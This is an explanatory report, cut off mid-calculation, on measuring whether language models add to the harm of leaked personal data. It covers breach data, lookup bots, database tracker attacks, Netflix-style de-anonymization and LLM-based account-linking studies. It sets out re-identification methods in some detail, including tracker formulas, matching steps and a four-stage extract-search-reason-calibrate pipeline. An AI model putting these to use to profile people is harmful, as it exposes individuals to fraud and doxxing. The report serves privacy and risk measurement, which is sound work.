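# Measuring how language models raise the harm of already-leaked data through aggregation

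## What leaked data is and how it was combined before language models

Leaked data consists of records that a breach, malware or an extortion gang has exposed and that nobody can take back. It includes customer tables, passwords, browser histories and company documents, and criminals have traded in it for decades. Most records are worth little on their own, but they can become dangerous through aggregation, which means joining records from several sources so that together they reveal or enable more than each does alone. The spread of language models has raised the question of how much these models add to that danger.

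Joan Tranter, an invented example, works in the accounts office of a building-supplies firm. Some years ago, an online shop leaked its customer table, including her name, personal email address, mobile number and home town. A gardening forum she left in 2012 also leaked her details, with the same email address and a password she has mostly stopped using. Last spring, a gang broke into her employer's network and published a staff list with names, job titles and line managers. A fraudster with only the shop record could send her a generic message about a parcel. The forum password probably wouldn't open any of her accounts, and anyone who rings the firm's switchboard could learn that a J. Tranter handles invoices. With all three records, the fraudster can ring Joan's mobile, claim to be from the firm's IT desk, mention her manager, and recite a password she recognises as proof that her account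 is in trouble.

A patient person with a search tool could do everything in that story without AI, which makes it hard to show that AI adds harm. Aggregation uplift is the extra harm that becomes possible when leaked data is pooled with a language model rather than with conventional tools alone. Measuring it requires a conventional baseline, which is what an attacker can achieve with only search tools, scripts and human labour.

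### The main kinds of leaked data

In *Stayin’ Alive*, Marjanov, Tsuchiya and colleagues followed 1,521 Telegram channels that trade stolen data. They labelled what each channel offered every week for a year, up to August 2025. Account credentials made up 22% of the labels, infostealer logs 21%, payment cards 19%, breached databases 18%, compiled personal information 14% and scans of identity documents 4%. These are shares of what sellers offered, so they don't show how many people were affected.

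A breached customer table is a snapshot of what one company stored about its customers. A password list contains only pairs of email addresses and passwords that someone has gathered from many breaches, usually without noting where each pair came from. Criminals try the pairs on other sites because people reuse passwords.

An infostealer log is the bundle of passwords, cookies and files that malware copies from one infected computer. *Tracking What Works* (2026) used 53,896 of these logs, which held details of the infected machines, their browser histories and lists of their files. A log is already a small aggregation, since everything in it comes from one machine and mostly from one person. Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their email address appears in known breaches. In one corpus, he found more than 1,100 rows for a single subscriber. He could tell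 from the website names alone that the man was German, drove a Mercedes, seemed to like whisky and probably worked with electronics.

Document dumps come from extortion gangs. Ransomware gangs used to make their money by encrypting a victim's files and selling back the key. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), they have shifted to threatening to publish stolen files, partly because companies now cope better with losing data than with having it released. A dump can mix contracts, personnel files, spreadsheets and scans, with no common format and no column to search on, so conventional tools are probably least useful for this kind of leaked data. Europol also describes an extortion service, announced in August 2025, that analyses a victim's stolen files and uses them to prepare call scripts and letters, for a fee that can exceed 20% of the ransom. A fee that high suggests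 that dumps are hard to analyse.

### Volume, staleness and duplication

Headline figures for leaked data, which run to billions of rows, are misleading. The best-documented case is a corpus that a college student compiled for his threat-intelligence project, Synthient, and gave to Have I Been Pwned so that victims could learn of their exposure. Hunt's *Inside the Synthient Threat Data* (October 2025) reports that the corpus held 23 billion rows, or 3.5 terabytes, of infostealer logs and password lists. The logs contained 183 million distinct email addresses, 91% of which were already in Have I Been Pwned. The remaining 16.4 million had never appeared in any breach known to the service.

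The password lists made up the larger part of the data. Hunt's *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All* reports 1.96 billion distinct addresses and 1.3 billion distinct passwords. Of those passwords, 625 million were new to the service, so a corpus with many repeats can still contain a lot of new data.

Another corpus, from February 2025, also had 23 billion rows, and Hunt published how he reduced it. Keeping only the valid lines left 9.7 billion, and removing repeats left 789 million pairs of website and email address. These pairs contained 284 million different addresses, about one for every 80 original rows. The number of rows can therefore far exceed the number of people affected. ZeroFox's *Flash Report*, on the "16 billion" credentials that made headlines in June 2025, identified 2.7 billion lines of website, login and password and inferred at least as many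 separate victims. That inference does not hold if one man can account for 1,100 lines. ZeroFox is more persuasive in concluding that somebody had very likely compiled the set from many infostealer logs, and that no single company had suffered a breach of that size.

Much of the repetition comes from resellers, who repost each other's files to attract attention and sometimes merge several old files into one that looks new. Synthient's *The Stealer Log Ecosystem* describes the same or similar files circulating hundreds of times within a week. Marjanov and colleagues found 185,000 distinct text files in their collection. About a quarter appeared more than once, and one appeared 384 times.

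Age is harder to measure because the passwords are undated, so Hunt asked a handful of subscribers about theirs. Several recognised passwords they had last used ten or more years earlier. Two found passwords they still used on some accounts, and one of them had a current password that was the old one with two exclamation marks added. Some of the passwords listed against Hunt's own email address were not his, including one that was an internet address from Perth. The sample is too small to give an error rate, but it suggests that an old record may still be informative when data is aggregated, since people change their habits less than their passwords. It also shows that false records are mixed in with true ones, so a profile of Joan built from such a corpus might well include a stranger's password.

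Stolen passwords also seem to be becoming less useful for getting into accounts. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* attributes this to falling password reuse, the spread of a second login check, and passkeys, which replace passwords. But a second login check doesn't hide Joan's job title or her manager's name. If Trend Micro is right, the personal details in a leak may come to matter more than the passwords.

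Much of this information comes from security vendors. ZeroFox, Trend Micro and Flare (which monitors criminal channels) sell protection against the dangers they describe, Synthient set out to compete with them, and Hunt sells subscriptions to businesses. These interests are no reason to disbelieve their counts, which are often lower than those in headlines, but they are a reason to treat claims about how much worse things are getting with care. University researchers such as Marjanov and colleagues provide some check, though the logs in *Tracking What Works* came through Flare's platform.

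### Joining leaks without a language model

Breach search services are more than a decade old. Krebs on Security (2017), a news site on cybercrime, reported that LeakedSource began selling access to stolen passwords in October 2015. Customers could enter any email address and pay to see the passwords that went with it. The site did not check that the address belonged to the customer.

A later service, WeLeakInfo, claimed to index more than 12 billion records from over 10,000 breaches, including names, usernames, phone numbers and passwords. It sold unlimited searches by the day, week or month until American authorities seized its domain, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *WeLeakInfo.com Domain Name Seized* (2020). Customers could also enter a password and get back every account that had ever used it, Krebs on Security (2021) explained. This is a simple form of record linkage,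 which means deciding that two records describe the same person. Two email addresses with the same unusual password probably belong to the same person. A later leak of the customer list showed that nearly 24,000 people had paid for the service by card. A near-copy with seven billion records followed, and the authorities seized that too, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *WeLeakInfo.to and Related Domain Names Seized*.

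The same lookups then moved into chat apps. A Telegram bot is a program that answers messages automatically. Tsuchiya, Yu and colleagues (2026) catalogued 32,071 of them in *A Large-Scale Study of Telegram Bots*, using data gathered in mid-2024. They classed 1,539 as serving underground trades and found that some of these let users search leaked databases by name or phone number. Only about one in twenty underground bots mentioned AI in its description.

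Bergeron (2026), in *Automated Telegram Bot Uses One Leak to Compile a Full Dossier*, describes the most complete example, which Flare found while monitoring criminal channels. The user submits one email address, and within seconds the bot returns a single profile combining past passwords, usernames, linked phone numbers and names from many breaches. Bergeron mentions no language model, and the lookup does not need one, because once somebody has indexed the leaks by email address, joining them takes an ordinary database query. Bergeron adds that a skilled analyst would have needed hours to build such a profile a few years ago, but this claim is hard to reconcile with WeLeakInfo, which was selling something close to such a profile before 2020. The article also compares the way risk grows with each added detail to an exponential curve. It does not measure that growth, but it gives a plausible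 sequence in which a name, then an employer, then an old password each make an approach more convincing.

Personal data is cheap to buy. Newsreel Asia's *A Telegram Bot Is Selling Indians’ Personal Data for ₹2.50 Per Search* quotes users who were startled by what a phone number brought up. In the United States, 404 Media's *The Secret Weapon Hackers Can Use to Dox Nearly Anyone in America* found a bot that sold a personal file, including driving-licence details, for $15 in Bitcoin. That file drew on data from credit bureaus rather than old breaches. This matters for the baseline because a real attacker can supplement leaked data with whatever else is for sale.

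These services are quick, and their accuracy has two measures. Precision is the share of claimed matches that are right, and recall is the share of true matches that are found. A cautious method that links only identical email addresses tends to have high precision but low recall, because it misses matches when someone uses different addresses. Martens, Kindhauser and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Aggregated Leaks on Privacy*, tested a conventional method on invented people whose records imitated 661 real leaks. They judged the legal and ethical risks of using real data too great, and inventing the data also meant they knew every correct match.

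Their method gives each shared detail a probability of pointing to the same person and then combines the details. If two records share details with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that they belong together is

1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.2) = 0.944.

When two records are linked through an intermediate record, the method multiplies the probabilities along the chain and drops any link that falls below a threshold. It reached a recall of 85% and a precision of 91% without a language model. Even when the imaginary people used a different email address for every service, the stronger versions of the method could recover up to 60% of their records. Many of the errors came from merging two people's clusters of records, so one wrong link could corrupt a whole profile.

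Martens and colleagues warn that their data was idealised, with no misspellings, gaps or junk, and they had to estimate how common each name or password was. Real leaks would presumably yield worse figures. Joan's shop and forum records share an email address, so any of the services above could join them. The staff list is harder to link to the other two because it has only her name and job, and linking it means deciding whether its J. Tranter is the same person.

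### What a language model might change

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write code. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a file system, to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Either might help with the parts of aggregation that a database query handles badly: reading a disorderly dump, matching records that share no identifier, and attribute inference, which means working out a fact about a person that no record states. An uplift study, which is an experiment comparing what people achieve with and without an AI system, can test whether they help and by how much.

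People who worry about AI and leaked data often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One is that AI helps criminals steal data. Europol says AI-powered tools for assembling code help ransomware operators switch between operations. That could increase the supply of leaked data, but once the shop's customer table has leaked, it makes no difference to Joan whether a model wrote the malware.

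Another is that AI helps criminals write attacks. Europol reports that fraudsters use generative AI to make their approaches more personal and convincing. Much of this is spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message tailored to its recipient. If a model makes a clumsy message to Joan fluent without changing its facts, it helps the fraudster but adds nothing to what the leaks reveal.

The remaining claim is that AI makes already-stolen data more harmful, and aggregation uplift concerns only this claim. In Joan's case, a model might match the J. Tranter on the staff list to the shop's customer, or find the one file among thousands of her employer's that shows which payments she can approve. The claim would be true if a fraudster with a bot and an afternoon to search would have missed what the model found. If the bot would have found the same thing, the uplift is zero.

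Better writing and better use of the data are sometimes hard to tell apart, because a tailored message needs both facts and prose. An experimenter can still separate them by giving the same facts to different writers, or different facts to the same writer.

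## Why combined records reveal more: lessons from database research

A fraudster who joins Joan Tranter's three records learns something that none of them contains. Since the 1970s, database researchers have studied why this happens. They mostly worried about insiders, such as clerks who are allowed to run some database queries but not others. Their results also explain what an outsider with leaked tables can do without a language model.

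### Inference and aggregation

A multilevel-secure database holds data at several levels of secrecy and shows each user only what that user's clearance allows. In a workshop paper collected in *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (Burns, 1993), Sushil Jajodia distinguishes several ways secrets can leak even when the database never shows users data above their clearance.

An inference problem arises when someone can work out a forbidden answer from permitted ones. Another paper in the volume, by Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel, gives the example of a flight with a secret destination. Someone who is allowed to look up the aircraft's range, its payload and the airfield it left from can rule out most airports, and can rule out more by checking which of the remaining airfields can handle that type of aircraft. Inference is therefore often a matter of degree. Jajodia describes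 a similar case in which a plane's fuel load is a clue to its destination, but so many destinations need the same amount of fuel that the clue does little harm.

In an aggregation problem, the whole collection is more sensitive than any item in it. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, where each entry is harmless but the full book is secret. *NCSC Technical Report 005*, written by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for an American government security centre, gives an example with a clearer danger. An adversary gains little from learning that one circuit in a communications network has failed. But a list of every failed circuit may show that the network temporarily depends on a single link, which the adversary could then attack.

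These researchers used "aggregation" more narrowly than to mean joining records from several sources, since a telephone directory needs no joining. Jajodia's term "data association" is closer to such joining. A list of employees' names may be harmless, and so may a list of salaries, but the pairing of each name with a salary is sensitive. Lunt (1990), in *Research Directions in Database Security, II*, reports a starker case, in which the number 17.3 is not secret until someone connects it with the yield of a particular weapon.

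Researchers disagreed about whether aggregation was a separate problem from inference. According to Ashby and colleagues, Lunt's 1989 paper "Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies" reserved the term "aggregation" for cases where somebody has explicitly classified a collection more highly than its items. By that definition, aggregation depends on an official's decision, while inference depends only on what the data implies. Ashby and colleagues suggest that the agency with the telephone directory might want to hide the size of its staff or the identity of certain employees, either of which a reader would infer from the directory. They also cite Catherine Meadows for the view that rules based on the size of a collection are unsound. In *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) proposed that data owners name the specific secrets that too large a release would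 expose.

Their proposal suits leaked data because an evaluator can test whether a dump of 40,000 files shows who at Joan's firm may approve a large payment, whereas nobody can test the general claim that the dump is dangerous. Quantity can still matter in itself. A fraudster with the firm's complete staff list can choose the best person to phone, which no single entry would allow.

### How a tracker works

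A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as how many people are in a group or what they earn in total, and keeps the individual records hidden. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that refusing questions about very small groups almost always fails to protect individuals. Many designers had believed that this rule would work.

Their worked example is a database of 12 university employees. It answers a question only if the group contains between two and ten people. The upper limit is there because a total for everyone except one person would reveal that person's figure by subtraction. A questioner knows that an employee called Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science, and wants to find out her salary. She is the only person who fits that description, so the database refuses the direct question. The questioner splits the description into two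 parts, "woman" and "computer science professor", and asks about larger groups:

| Group | Number of people | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Women who are not computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| Difference | 1 | $15,000 |

The first column of figures confirms that Dodd is the only match, and the second gives her salary. The database was right to give all four answers under its own rule. The group in the second row is the tracker. For any description that splits into parts A and B, and any count or total q,

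q(A and B) = q(A) − q(A and not B).

This tracker works only for Dodd, but Denning and colleagues also found general trackers, which work for anyone in the database. Suppose the database has n records and refuses groups smaller than k or larger than n − k. Any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members is then a general tracker, and for a small forbidden group C,

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T).

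The formula works because the first two terms include everyone once and the members of C a second time, while the last two subtract everyone once. The example has seven men, so "men" can serve as T. Dodd's salary is then $119,000 + $90,000 − $104,000 − $90,000, which is again $15,000.

Trackers are also easy to find. In one medical database, ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Someone who knows ten characteristics of such a patient can find a tracker in at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) questions. Asking them by hand would have been tedious, but a short script can do it quickly. Stricter limits on group size would make the database useless for statistics and still might not protect the records.

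The only fact the questioner in this example needed from outside the database was that Dodd is a woman who teaches computer science. Her colleagues and students all know this, and nobody would think to mark it secret.

### Identification in bits

Information theory gives a way to count how much such details contribute. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Singling out one person among N takes log₂ N bits, so for the roughly 340 million people in the United States the requirement is

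log₂ 340,000,000 ≈ 28.3 bits.

Singling out one person from the whole world's population takes about 33 bits of information, as Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) point out in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*. If a share p of the population has some characteristic, learning that a person has it supplies −log₂ p bits. A person's sex supplies about one bit, and a rare disease supplies many more.

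The magazine American Scientist (2014) gives round figures for three everyday details, with 30,000 ZIP codes (American postcodes) and 36,500 possible birth dates. If people were evenly spread over all the possibilities, the details would supply these amounts:

| Detail | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 1.0 |
| ZIP code | 30,000 | 14.9 |
| Birth date | 36,500 | 15.2 |
| All three | 2.19 billion | 31.0 |

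The three details total more than 28.3 bits, but some people would still share all three by chance. American Scientist calculates that 87% of a population of 300 million would be unique. Real people cluster in large towns and certain age groups, so the details supply fewer bits about most of them. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found the extreme case at Camp Pendleton, a military base in California, where a 21-year-old man shared his sex, ZIP code and year of birth with 4,099 others. Picking him out would take another 12 bits, but his exact birthday supplies only about 8.5, leaving around 11 candidates.

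Bits also add up only when the details are independent. A fraudster who already has Joan's postcode gains no more bits from her home town, even though it has its own column in the table.

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) is the best-known measurement of uniqueness in real populations. Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Many American states were distributing hospital records that omitted names but included ZIP codes and details of birth and sex. Anyone could use those details to match a diagnosis to a voter. Sweeney calls such a set of details a quasi-identifier, meaning that together they pick out one person or very few, although none does so alone.

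Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that the combination of sex, ZIP code and full birth date was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. The figure fell to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county. Golle later repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap because Sweeney's paper did not describe its method in enough detail, but he suspected the age data. The 1990 census gave ages by ZIP code only in bands, and Sweeney's tables do use broad ones, such as 25 to 34. American Scientist also reached 87% by assuming that people are spread evenly, and clustering should make the true figure lower. Golle's estimate is therefore probably closer, and it still means that most Americans are unique on three details they routinely put on forms.

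Golle's figures also show how much protection comes from making a detail less precise. Replacing the full date of birth with the month and year reduces the share of unique people from 63% to 4.2%, and using only the year reduces it to 0.2%. The same idea underlies k-anonymity. A person is k-anonymous if at least k people in the data, including that person, share the same quasi-identifier. A publisher can make the dates and places in the records less precise until this holds for everyone.

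K-anonymity has two weaknesses that matter here. First, people in a group can share the same secret as well as the same quasi-identifier. In Sweeney's sample table of 12 patients, cutting birth dates to the year makes two Black women born in 1965 in the same ZIP code indistinguishable. Both have hypertension, so the blurring doesn't hide that diagnosis. Second, the publisher has to guess in advance which details an attacker will have. Leaked data is even more exposed, because nobody blurred it before it got out.

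A quasi-identifier can consist of technical details about a device rather than personal details. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis and colleagues, 2024) studies fingerprinting, in which a website combines attributes of a visitor's device to recognise the visitor without cookies. Infostealer logs also describe the infected machine, so an attacker might be able to connect two logs that share no password or email address.

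### The Netflix matching method

When records hold hundreds of details, even the idea of a fixed quasi-identifier no longer works. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) demonstrated this with film ratings in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*. Netflix had published the ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Most films had been rated by hundreds of people, so a single film usually didn't identify anyone. But each subscriber had rated only a small part of the catalogue, and the vast majority of records were not even similar to any other record in the dataset.

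An attacker starts with a few things he knows about one person. He might remember some films that a colleague talked about at lunch, roughly when, and whether she liked them. The matching then takes four steps:

1. For every record in the dataset, the program checks each remembered film to see whether the record contains a similar rating on a similar date.
2. It gives more weight to matches on rarely rated films. If half of all subscribers have rated a film, finding it in a record supplies one bit. If only 250 have rated it, finding it supplies 11 bits. Singling out one of 500,000 records takes 18.9 bits, so two obscure films may be enough, while a dozen blockbusters are not.
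3. It adds up the weighted matches to give each record a score. The simplest version of the method scores a record by its worst match instead, which means that one misremembered film can rule out the right record. A weighted sum tolerates such mistakes.
4. It compares the best score with the second best. If the gap is large relative to the general spread of scores, it accepts the best record as a match. Otherwise it reports no match.

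The last step is needed because some record always scores highest, even when the person is not in the data. The published set covered only about an eighth of Netflix's subscribers, so the colleague was probably missing from it. If the best record scores 22 and the next scores 9, the best one is very likely hers. If the scores are 12 and 11, the program has probably found two strangers who like the same sort of film. Rejecting matches when the top two scores are close lowers recall somewhat but raises precision.

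Narayanan and Shmatikov report that two to eight movie ratings were enough to identify a subscriber's Netflix record, even though the dates could be off by up to 14 days and some of the ratings could be completely wrong. They then identified the Netflix records of known users by matching them with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). Those records suggested the users' political preferences, among other things.

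The editor of KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, noted that the method had found strong matches for only two of the few dozen IMDb users in the test, both with unusual ratings of less popular films, and concluded that it threatened very few subscribers. But even if all the IMDb users had been Netflix subscribers, only about one in eight of them, or five out of 40, would have been in the published data, so finding two is less reassuring than it looks. The editor does have a point about outside knowledge, because an attacker still has to obtain the few ratings that may be enough to identify someone, and many people never post any. An attacker who already holds several other leaks about the same person is in a much better position.

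In their 2019 article, Narayanan and Shmatikov list later work that identified people from their movements, card payments, browsing histories and writing style. They also say that companies that link their customer data mostly don't need such methods, because the records already contain scrambled versions of the same phone numbers or email addresses. Leaked records can likewise be linked by shared email addresses and passwords, so statistical matching is only necessary when the records have neither in common.

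Matching of this kind can be accurate on real people. Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* describes another project, in which researchers linked profiles of volunteers in a genetics study to voter lists and other public records. The names they predicted were correct 84–97% of the time, a measure of precision that excludes the profiles they did not name.

### Defences that need a gatekeeper

Database owners have two main ways to stop people from combining answers. They can monitor the questions people ask or make the answers less exact.

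In query auditing, the system keeps a history of each user's questions and, before answering a new one, checks whether the answer would reveal a secret when combined with earlier ones. An auditor could catch the tracker attack on Dodd at the last subtraction. Jajodia thought that auditing might also deter people, but warned that it could be too cumbersome in practice and would detect only a few kinds of inference. It also fails when users collude, since two people can each ask half of the questions, according to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo. In 1991, Jajodia called a complete solution an elusive goal, and the problem was still open enough in 2002 for Farkas and Jajodia to survey it again in *The Inference Problem*.

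The alternative is to add random noise to the answers, one of the techniques Denning and Schlorer discuss in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*. Differential privacy gives this approach a mathematical guarantee. A program satisfies it at level ε if adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any possible set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the output looks almost the same whether or not Dodd is in the database. A questioner who tries the tracker gets $15,000 plus a random error large enough to hide Dodd's salary.

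A persistent questioner might repeat the questions and average the errors away. The composition rule sets a limit on how much he can gain. If two answers with independent noise have levels ε₁ and ε₂, an observer who sees both faces the product of the two factors:

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

Privacy losses add up. Ten answers at 0.1 each total 1, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7. A hundred total 10, and the factor rises to about 22,000. The owner therefore sets a total budget and stops answering when it runs out. Narayanan and Shmatikov say researchers typically consider a level of about 1 acceptable. They criticise Apple for a system that used 16 per day, a risk more than a million times greater.

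Neither defence helps once the data has leaked, because both depend on a gatekeeper who holds the records and controls the answers. Somebody who downloads the shop's customer table can search the exact records as often as he likes, without being logged. The composition rule can't measure the damage either, because an exact record shows with certainty that its subject is in the data, and no finite ε describes that. If a thief steals only statistics to which the owner had already added noise, the guarantee still holds, since no later calculation can weaken it. But the data that criminals most want to steal has to be exact, because a shop needs exact addresses to deliver parcels and a company needs exact passwords to log its staff in.

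### Counting joins and outside knowledge

The number of fields in a collection of leaks is a poor measure of its harm, because a single new field can let someone join records that were separate. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel give an example in Burns's collection. A company keeps its employees' names in one table and their salaries in another, with different serial numbers in each. Only a secret third table shows which serial numbers belong together. Then a designer adds each employee's start date to the salary table. The date is not secret, and colleagues often remember when somebody joined. If only one person started in a particular week, anyone who remembers when that person joined can find their salary. Putting the date in the table of names instead would have added just as many fields without revealing anyone's salary.

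Counting the joins between leaks is therefore more useful. A file with 50 columns about anonymous purchases may add nothing to anyone's profile, while a two-column file pairing people's private email addresses with their work ones can connect everything criminals have on a person at home with everything they have on that person at work.

Joan's staff list shows how to judge a doubtful join. Suppose she lives and works in a town of 40,000 people. Singling her out takes 15.3 bits. If one person in 20,000 is called Tranter, the surname supplies 14.3 bits, and if one in ten has a first name beginning with J, the initial supplies another 3.3. The total of 17.6 bits is more than the 15.3 needed, but it doesn't confirm that the J. Tranter on the staff list is the Joan Tranter in the shop's table. Surnames run in families, so the bits are not independent. If Joan has a husband called John, the entry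 could just as well be his. The join also depends on her living near her work, which neither record states.

Assumptions like this are the hardest part to model, because nobody can know exactly what an attacker knows. Many database researchers therefore considered only inferences from data inside the database, which makes the problem manageable but misses outside knowledge such as the remembered start date. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel proposed including outside knowledge by having a program try to prove the secret from the permitted data, assuming missing facts where necessary. Each assumption adds a penalty to the proof's score, small for facts that a user probably knows and large for obscure ones, so a low score warns that a user could infer the secret. For Joan, the assumption that she lives near her work would add a small penalty, while the assumption that no relative of hers works at the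 same firm would add a larger one.

The web can substitute for some of this knowledge. *Web-Based Inference Detection* (Staddon, Golle and Zimny) describes a tool for checking documents before release. The tool picks out the important words, searches the web for combinations of them, and looks for new words in the results. If a search on harmless words from a redacted file keeps returning the same person's name, a reader could probably find that name too.

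Such searches belong in the conventional baseline. If an evaluator let the model search the web but not the human attacker, the evaluation would credit the model with results that came from the search engine. Language models do have some outside knowledge, such as which job titles can usually approve payments. They can also suggest assumptions to fill gaps in a chain of reasoning. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel expected a person to check such assumptions one by one.

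## How language models link records and infer missing facts

The Netflix method worked because both sets of records listed films, ratings and dates, which a program can compare column by column. But much of the data people leave behind is prose. If Joan Tranter wrote on the gardening forum about her allotment, her bad knee and the month-end rush at work, a database query could not match her posts to other records. Somebody had to read them, work out what sort of person wrote them, and look for someone who fitted. Language models can now do this reading, and since 2023 researchers have been measuring how well they do it.

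### Linking in four stages

The most detailed study of linking comes from Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They tried to match accounts that people run under invented names with those people's real names, or with other accounts of theirs. This is record linkage in which the records consist of prose. The method has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model reads what an account has posted and writes a short summary of its owner, covering such things as home town, trade and hobbies. The Netflix attack could skip this stage.
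2. **Search.** A program converts each summary into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "grows dahlias" lands near "enters flower shows" although they share no words. Comparing numbers is cheap, and the program can pick the 100 most similar candidates out of tens of thousands.
3. **Reason.** A model reads the shortlist and chooses the likeliest candidate or none. A more capable model then checks that one pair.
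4. **Calibrate.** Each match gets a confidence score, and the attacker keeps only the matches above some threshold. As with the Netflix method, a higher threshold trades recall for precision.

Lermen and colleagues mainly tested this method on 987 profiles from LinkedIn, where people publish their careers under their own names. The task was to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers knew the correct matches because these users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. Before the test, the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to use 332 fixed attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers.

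| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With the reasoning stage | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning stage matters most when the attacker wants to be nearly certain of a match. Embeddings are good at finding people who resemble the target, but a town may have several Python programmers who cycle to work. The reasoning stage has to identify the only one who also mentions a year in Norway.

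The method also works fairly well with many candidates. At 90% precision, its recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to 27% recall with 100 million candidates, which is closer to the size of a big leak. This estimate assumes that a linear trend fitted to pools of up to 89,000 candidates holds for pools about a thousand times larger.

The gap of 45 percentage points does not reliably measure uplift, because the adapted Netflix method is a poor stand-in for a conventional attacker. The method could use only its 332 attributes, and the posts contained few of them. A person with a search engine could have read the posts. Lermen and colleagues say their system does in minutes what could take an investigator hours, but they did not time any investigators.

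The researchers also tested an agent with web access, which is closer to how a person would work. They gave it anonymised summaries of 338 Hacker News users and asked it to name them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for almost all the others. This is a recall of 67% at 90% precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Using the same approach, they named 13 of 25 academics who posted on Reddit, but only 9 of 36 people who had asked there for career advice, many of whom wrote about their work in general terms. The researchers could not tell how much of this success came from the agent and how much from the search engine.

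### When there is little to go on

Another experiment used only opinions about films. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in a general film forum and in more specialised ones, and treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts. At 99% precision, the method linked the two sets for 2.8% of users, while the adapted Netflix method linked none.

Nearly half of these users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for this group and 48.1% for users who had mentioned ten or more films in both. A model can't extract details a person never wrote, so the amount of overlapping detail probably limits linking at least as much as the choice of method.

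*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on data that already suited the classical method. The agents received a few of a subscriber's Netflix ratings, with errors added, and had to find that subscriber among 1,000. The ranges for the classical method reflect two settings for how far dates could differ.

| Films known | Classical method | Agent using GPT-5 |
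|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% |

With two films, the agent has a clear lead over the classical method, but with eight, the classical method leaves almost no room for improvement. The lead at two films also needs some qualification, because an agent using a different model, Claude 4.5, scored only 53.3% and varied widely between runs. In addition, the classical method gives no answer in close cases, and this scoring counts each of those as a failure.

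Ko and colleagues stress that their agents needed only general instructions in plain English, whereas the original attack took expertise to design. That matters for a new kind of data, but less for leaked customer tables, because services such as WeLeakInfo had already let people use such tables without that expertise.

### The base-rate problem

In the LinkedIn test, every person had a matching account, but a fraudster can't assume that a match exists. If Joan's employer has 200 staff and one adult in 100 is a customer of the online shop, about two of the names on the staff list will appear in the shop's table. The correct result for the other 198 or so is "no match".

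The effect on precision is easy to calculate. If 10,000 queries all have a true match, a recall of 45.1% gives 4,510 correct claims. At 99% precision there is one wrong claim for every 99 correct ones, which makes 46 wrong claims, or about 0.46% of queries. Now suppose that fewer queries have a true match but the method still makes a wrong claim for 0.46% of all queries:

| Queries with a true match | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Precision |
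|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,510 | 46 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 451 | 46 | 91% |
| 100 | 45 | 46 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 46 | 9% |

The method is no worse in the last row than in the first, and it still finds 45.1% of the people who have a match. But when only one query in 100 has a match, half of its claimed matches are wrong. A fraudster may not mind, since a wrong match might only waste a phone call. An evaluator who counted every claimed match as a person exposed would overstate the harm by a factor of two.

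The calculation assumes that queries without a match produce wrong claims at the same rate as queries with one. The rate for unmatched queries could well be higher, because a lookalike may become the best match when the right person, who usually matches better, isn't in the pool. The LinkedIn test can't show whether it is higher, because it contained no unmatched queries. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of false claims in their tests should carry over to ordinary accounts, but precision would not carry over even if that rate did.

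They examine the problem themselves with a different dataset, in which they split each Reddit user's history into two parts at least a year apart. Their formula is

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of queries that have a match and R is recall. W is the share of matchable queries that get a wrong name, and F is the share of unmatchable queries that get any name at all. The table above sets both W and F to 0.46%. To measure F, Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 histories that had no counterpart in the pool.

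They found that the method could still reach a recall of about 9% at 90% precision even if only one query in 10,000 had a match. This doesn't contradict the table, because an attacker can raise the confidence threshold as matches become rarer, giving up most of the recall to keep the precision. The figure for one in 10,000 is shaky, though. It requires F to be no more than about one in a million:

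(0.0001 × 0.09) / 9 = 0.000001.

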